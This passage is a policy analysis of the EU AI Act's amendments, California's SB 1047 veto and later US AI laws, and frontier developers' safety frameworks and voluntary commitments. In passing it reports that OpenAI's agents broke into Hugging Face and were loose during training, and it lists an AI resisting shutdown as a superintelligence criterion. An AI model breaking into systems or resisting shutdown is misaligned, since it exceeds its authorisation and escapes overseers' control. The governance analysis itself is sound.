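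On a favourable reading, legislators corrected rules that companies couldn't yet follow. A company that sells hiring software needs technical standards that define compliance, and those standards were late. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, cites the delay in the amendment's opening paragraphs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers.

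Critics can reply that the EU gave way to pressure and used the standards as an excuse. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay. Only two months later, her own institution proposed one, though this didn't flatly contradict her, since she had also stressed that the standards must be ready. The EU has also shelved a separate plan that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

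The Omnibus was probably a bit of both, but people worried about extinction don't need to settle the proportions, because the delayed rules were mostly about hiring, credit and the safety of ordinary products. An adequate society would postpone rules that nobody can comply with, and an inadequate one might easily do the same, so the delay is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

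The legislators' decision to leave the general-purpose rules alone is more informative. They could have amended any part of the Act, and these rules bind American AI companies most directly. If fear of the US government had driven the changes, we would expect these rules to have been among the first cut. The loss of the liability plan matters more for catastrophic risk than the delay does, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even when no inspector is watching.

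### Attention, quality, speed and follow-through

The Act does well on attention. The EU wrote loss of control into its rules and appointed a panel of 60 independent experts two months before enforcement began. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

The technical quality is mixed. The four duties are sensible, and the inspection rules are better than anything the safety institutes have. But besides the doubt about testing, the rules may not fully cover models trained on biological data. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the Commission's guidance seems to cover mainly language models, although a biological model trained with as much computing power might help someone design a worse pathogen. The guidance isn't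 legally binding, so the AI Office could fix this without a new law.

A larger weakness is that the office relies heavily on what developers say about their own models. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results itself. The Commission has the legal right to do this, but it may not have enough people. In June 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety. By October, The New Indian Express put the total at around 125, so either the office had shrunk as its workload grew or the two sources counted staff differently.

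The Act's worst feature is how long it took to take effect. Enforceable powers over general-purpose models began five years and a little over three months after the proposal, and three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The second figure is a fairer measure, because the proposal contained no real rules for such models. The powers began three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing embarrassed the Commission, although having the powers three weeks earlier would hardly have prevented the attack.

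Future changes needn't take as long. The Commission can adjust the criteria for systemic risk without a new law. The Omnibus, the best example of the EU acting quickly on AI, went from proposal to law in about eight months, but it mainly delayed parts of the Act.

The Commission has followed through respectably so far. Its powers started on the promised date, shortly after President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. It sent the first requests within a month, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions when their earlier answers fell short. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

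### How far it is a response to frontier AI

The EU would probably have passed some version of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act even if language models had never improved. Most of the Act is therefore evidence of the EU's well-established habit of regulating products, although people often cite it as proof that society is responding to the danger of advanced AI.

But legislators wrote most of the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and did so quickly. The Parliament voted for its version less than seven months after the release, and the deal with national governments followed in December 2023. Those governments then kept the chapter through the Omnibus, after that year's excitement had faded. The chapter is good evidence that a government can turn concern about frontier AI into binding duties.

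Luck played a large part, though. The EU happened to have an AI bill still open to amendment when the need became obvious. If the Commission had drafted a new law in 2023 and taken as long as it did with the AI Act, its powers would have started in 2028. A legislature without a suitable bill to amend might be much slower, so the EU's success is rather weak evidence of what will happen elsewhere. American states, for example, had to write laws on frontier models from scratch.

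The stronger test will be whether the Commission uses the powers it now has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adequate society would have a 70 per cent chance of forcing a frontier developer to make an important safety change by the end of 2027, and an ineffective one a 30 per cent chance. Either outcome would then shift the odds by a factor of about 2.3, towards adequacy if the Commission forced such a change and towards ineffectiveness if it didn't. Opening proceedings in December or January would be much weaker evidence of adequacy, because an ineffective regulator can also open a case and let it drag on until the models are obsolete.

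## Reading the SB 1047 veto and later American AI law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a new bill on the most capable AI models, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Some people worried about AI concluded that governments will back down whenever the industry objects. Others thought Newsom had rejected a clumsy bill and would sign a better one. American lawmakers have done enough since then to test both explanations.

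### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modified versions of them. That computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

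Before training such a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol detailed enough for outsiders to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

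Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued for damages, asked a court to stop a violation, and sought a penalty if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Even for the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

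Several of SB 1047's duties began before training, so the bill would have covered models still under development, which the EU AI Act may not cover. Its ban on dangerous models exempted testing, but a developer whose model escaped during a test would probably have had to report the escape.

The bill was vaguer about how careful developers had to be. It required "reasonable care", and a court could have considered how a company's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors. A careless company might therefore have seemed reasonable if the rest of the industry was careless too.

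### Amendments, votes and lobbying

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The March 2024 text would have created a state body to oversee frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators later gave that job to a nine-member board inside an existing agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. In August they replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that models were safe with one for reasonable care, and added protections for open-source models, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

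Many of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which had signalled in July that it could support an amended bill. Anthropic was never enthusiastic, but on 21 August it told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. Meta was harder to satisfy, and one of its policy staff told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that this was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

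Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead. Eight trade and policy groups also opposed it and asked Newsom for a veto in a letter described in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so only the Senate vote was large enough. California's legislature never attempted an override, but that is hardly evidence of anything, because it has not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

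### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". It would also impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

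The first objection is that the bill covered too little, and the second is that it covered too much. Both have some force. Computing power is as crude a measure of danger here as in the EU's law, but the bill required a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027, which partly answers the first objection. The second is weaker, because a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most of its users want help with their homework. Newsom seemed to prefer regulating AI by its use, the approach that had already failed to fit general-purpose models in the EU.

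Newsom also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. They dealt with specific, known risks such as deepfakes, so they are little evidence of how California would handle catastrophic risks, but they do show that the state was willing to regulate AI despite the veto.

### What each explanation predicted

We can't tell from the veto message whether Newsom gave way to the industry, because a governor who had done so would also have offered respectable reasons. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, criticised the decision in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill had "missed the mark in key ways" (CalChamber, 2024). Both reactions were predictable, so neither is evidence of whether he gave way.

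If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it was badly targeted, we would expect him to sign a later bill that kept serious duties but identified dangerous models by a better method than computing power. If he vetoed it because he had yielded to the industry, we would expect either no later law or one without the parts that companies most disliked, whatever its threshold.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory audits. His stated objections to SB 1047 would lead us to expect nearly the opposite.

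In Newsom's defence, a rough threshold does less harm when the duties are light, because a company that shouldn't have been covered only has to publish some documents. When he vetoed SB 1047, he also announced that experts would help the state work out its next steps (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53.

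The industry explanation fits better in a milder version, that American states will pass rules on frontier AI that at least some of the leading developers can accept. The strongest version, that California would never regulate frontier AI, turned out to be wrong. It was never very plausible, because even the Chamber of Commerce expected work on new standards in 2025.

### The state laws that passed

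New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and had it amended to match California's law closely.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2025, with audits from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Follow a published safety protocol, test models, be able to shut them down | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
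| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with damages | Civil penalties only | Civil penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

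SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company of that size. But the laws make a company's published safety framework enforceable, so breaking it is illegal as well as embarrassing. A company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change.

Illinois's SB 315 brought back annual audits, one of the provisions that SB 53 left out, and it drew unexpected support from AI companies. In June 2026 OpenAI was urging Congress to build on existing state measures, including the Illinois one, which Anthropic also supported, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. OpenAI may have come to think that audits are a good idea. It may also have been willing to accept the states' terms to get a single national rule. A person familiar with the industry's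 thinking told Semafor that companies were "growing impatient" as the states moved ahead of Washington.

The Illinois law is weaker evidence of political will than SB 1047 would have been, because the largest developers supported it and lawmakers did not have to act against their wishes. It may reduce risk just as well, since an audit finds the same problems whether or not the company wanted it.

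The three states' laws aren't independent either, since New York copied much of California's and all three states were responding to the same models and the same inaction in Congress. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin was still calling for California to "take big steps immediately" as a stopgap, so at least one prominent advocate thinks existing state laws are far from sufficient.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

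Federal rules have been less durable than state ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders without Congress. Biden had asked Congress to legislate. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reports little follow-up.

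Republicans in Congress instead tried pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reported that the ban had lost virtually all its support before the vote. Once the ban was certain to fail, its backers had no reason to vote for it, so the result is not proof that almost no senator favours pre-emption, although people sometimes cite it as such.

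In December 2025 Trump tried to do some of the same by executive order, moving to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI. An executive order can put pressure on states but can't repeal their laws, and in March 2026 the White House renewed its call for Congress to override them. Six Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

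Whether pre-emption is bad for adequacy depends on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 ban would have removed them without a replacement, while the 2026 plans would substitute federal rules, some of which are stronger than any state law passed so far.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed of these is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers of frontier models would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". SB 1047 gave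 no official that power, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to impose such limits.

"Imminent" is a demanding standard, though. A model that quietly sabotages safety research might be very dangerous without anyone being able to show that the risk is imminent. The wider package that includes the bill would also override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and Trahan's office said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

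Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already met the second criterion when they broke into Hugging Face, so the ban could apply to systems much less powerful than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

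Senate majority leader John Thune negotiated with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were discussing a duty of care much like the one Newsom had vetoed, with government auditors to test products and a way to block unsafe models through the federal courts. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. This was quite a change for Cruz, who a year earlier had wanted no state enforcement and had offered no federal rules in exchange. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

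On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy the same way. It would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software for drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

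These two objections are very weak evidence, because in a chamber of a hundred people somebody will object to almost any serious bill, whether or not their society is adequate. Cruz may simply have preferred his own draft. The stalled negotiations matter more, because the people in them could have brought a bill to a vote.

The House did no better. In September, Obernolte, who was working through committee, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Some House Democrats wanted him to delay the September recess until the House had passed safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported, but the recess went ahead. While company heads signed a voluntary accord at the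 White House, Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that on 4 December there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. More than three years after Biden's order, Congress had set no binding safety rules for frontier models.

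### What voters want

Weak public support doesn't explain the lack of a federal law. In December 2025, months before the agent breaches, a survey of 1,001 registered voters found that 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* also reports that 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast.

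Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News survey, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to do it, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The margin of error was three points, so the top three were roughly level. A member of Congress could tell from the poll that people wanted caution, but not that they wanted a federal law.

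The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 showed how hard it is to turn this concern into pressure. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. There are several problems with reading this result as a mandate for AI safety.

The first is the subject of the question. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes its figure of over half as being about AI data centres, the large buildings that house the computers. In earlier CBS polling, people objected to having one nearby because of its effect on the environment and local resources. Voters who dislike AI also tend to dislike data centres, so the answers reflect some general suspicion of AI, but they don't show how many voters were thinking about a catastrophe.

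Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. In the national results from CBS News (2026), about nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, so 56 per cent is rather low by comparison. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of them were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes national bans on data centres, but its count is still useful evidence against the idea of a nationwide revolt.

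Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permits and protects households from the cost of powering data centres. The election didn't produce the bill, which its sponsors had introduced in September. Although the safety bills have stalled, this vote shows that Congress can act on AI, with large majorities, when voters see the problem on their electricity bills. Voters can't see the risk of extinction in this way, and a society that responds only to problems it can see may respond to AI too late.

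The ineffective hypothesis predicts this gap between public demand and legislation. A law passed because of polls showing that people want AI to slow down should change an adequacy estimate a good deal, but another such poll should hardly change it.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, counts at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats for them. Wiener will be among the new representatives, and he has a plan for federal safety standards, independent verification and fines.

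Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republicans. That looks achievable, since Republican senators such as Kennedy and Josh Hawley have pushed for action on AI.

Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and two weeks later he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would take 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those remaining, and up to 40 Republican representatives, again assuming that no Democrat defects. That assumption is generous, since a Democratic governor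 vetoed SB 1047.

Wiblin, who wants strong rules, thinks there isn't yet a large enough majority for a law that would slow development. He expects more support for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft, and perhaps for whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports. Compulsory reports would also help the planned incident channel with China work.

### How far to update

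The table below applies the earlier invented example of a governor's decision to SB 1047 and extends it to December 2026. It starts from an adequacy estimate of 16 per cent and leaves out inattention for simplicity. All the probabilities are guesses.

| Event | Probability if ineffective | Probability if adequate | Adequacy estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes SB 1047 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 20% |
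| Newsom vetoes it | 0.75 | 0.5 | 14% |
| California enacts SB 53 a year later | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16% |
| New York and Illinois pass their laws | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Congress passes no frontier safety law by December 2026 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 13% |

On these numbers, the veto should have lowered confidence by about six points in 2024. The size of the drop depends mostly on how good the bill was. If someone thought an adequate governor had an 80 per cent chance of signing it, their confidence should have fallen from 20 to 6 per cent. If they thought an adequate governor was no more likely to sign it than any other, their confidence should not have changed. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and even Amodei, who was hesitant, thought it probably did more good than harm. A moderate drop therefore seems right, but a collapse in confidence was hard to justify from one governor's decision about one bill.

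The later state laws recover about four of the six points. They don't recover the rest because the veto seemed to show that a government won't impose serious liability on frontier developers against the wishes of most of the industry, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't attempt this. An inadequate society would be nearly as likely as an adequate one to pass such laws, so the likelihood ratio for SB 53 is only about 1.1.

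Congress's failure to act counts for about five points against adequacy, almost as much as the veto. It has had far less attention as a single piece of evidence because it didn't happen on a particular day. Adequacy is about the institutions a society actually has, and American institutions allow one president to block a federal law unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him. The failure therefore counts even if it mostly reflects one president's opinions. A different election result in 2024 might have produced a law, although Congress passed nothing under Biden either. Unless Trump or enough Republicans change their minds, a strong federal law will have to wait until at least 2029.

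## Reading the companies' voluntary commitments and their revisions

Until Congress passes a law, the main limits on American frontier developers are ones they wrote themselves. Some are voluntary commitments that several companies made together, usually at a government's invitation. Others are in each company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards the company says it will have in place. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the framework they publish, but they can still rewrite it, so how and when they do is some of the best evidence of how reliable their promises are.

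### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A company writing a framework has to decide which abilities would be dangerous, how it will detect them in a model, what protection the model then needs, and what happens if that protection isn't ready.

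OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in hacking if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help.

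OpenAI's staff look for these abilities with automated tests, and can add slower studies with outside experts. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses a request, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which advises on whether the model has crossed a threshold. Top management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

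Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Examples are filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. Until OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

The halt is the only part likely to do a company much commercial harm. A serious developer would want most of the testing and security anyway, but stopping could let a rival take the market. This gives a company a reason not to find that its model has crossed the threshold, and the company itself sets that threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its own framework.

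It is also unclear which promises the law now covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework", separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how it meets California's law and the EU Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. If courts treat only the compliance documents as enforceable, the companies' most ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

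### Three rounds of joint promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made content, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. They did not promise to take any particular action if tests found dangerous abilities.

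The White House took two attempts to define which models the commitments covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models ever qualified. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a different but overlapping group of sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

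Anyone can check whether a framework exists. Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with one in early 2026, so at least four of the sixteen had produced nothing comparable a year after the deadline. The companies still did better than the ministers in Seoul, who promised thresholds of their own and never delivered any. As a result, developers themselves chose most of the thresholds in use.

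Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

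*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Neither Basu nor Mascellino mentions a deadline, a capability threshold or a duty to publish what the auditors find.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
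| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test, share information, secure weights | Publish a framework with thresholds | Four layers of control and audit |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None reported |
| If the risk is too high | No promise | Don't develop or deploy the model | Board committee sees that problems get fixed |
| Outside check | Outsiders help test models | Anyone can read the framework | Outside auditor reports to the board |

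Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify them. The three rounds have not steadily improved by these standards. The Seoul promises are the most precise, because they include a date and say when a company must stop. The accord is better on who does the checking, and it explicitly covers training, when some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were loose. It also includes audits similar to the annual ones in SB 1047, but has no penalty for a company that skips them. Only the board sees the audits, so they don't help the public much. The accord, as reported, also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model, though the companies haven't formally withdrawn that promise.

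### Whether the companies kept the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a point where those documents were enough to show that the company had done what it promised.

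The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. For catastrophic risk, their scores matter more than the average, which includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce that don't build the most capable models.

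The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This commitment is among the most important of the eight, because a thief who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to be discreet about their defences. Wang and colleagues accept this, but think most companies could say more without harming themselves. Scores can also be too high. For example, one question was whether a company advances AI safety research, and any large developer can point to a few papers.

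The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have tested their models for dangerous abilities without promising the White House they would. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they did about each promise and how this differs from what they would have done anyway. In 2023 the White House didn't ask for anything like that or set up a way of monitoring the results. University researchers made the first comprehensive check two years later. We would expect an adequate society to have assigned somebody to do this from the start, so the lack of monitoring is probably better evidence about adequacy than the 53 per cent.

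### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to version 3.0

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that sentence. Anthropic now recommends strict safeguards to the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

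| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Don't train or deploy | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended to the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research ability | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
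| Duty at that threshold | Make an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | Pursue published goals; a "strong argument" is recommended to the industry |
| Future safety work | Safeguards specified two levels ahead | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also have to press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and most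 readers seem to have taken the pledge as unconditional.

So version 3.0 changed the starting point more than the principle. Under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because that uncertainty used to keep the safeguards strong and will now tend to keep them weak. In version 3.0 the company concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply.

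Anthropic's main reason for revising its commitments is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argues that exact lists of future safeguards had proved too rigid.

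Williams and Freund largely accept the first argument but think it proves less than Anthropic claims. A pause by a leading developer would have been a striking signal, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective problem. A Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the danger is too high but that it will proceed anyway won't have the same effect. They also worry that companies which copied Anthropic's policy will now copy its retreat without adopting the new reports. And if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign for it harder than it had.

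Williams and Freund still ended up viewing the revised policy more favourably than when they began. Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same. The Risk Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Williams and Freund had doubted the company would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

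Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 guarantees an outside review only if a report both covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. According to its change log, Anthropic (2026), the company went a little further in April by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. By then it had also met two of its roadmap goals, though one of these only required it to launch a set of ambitious security projects, not to finish them.

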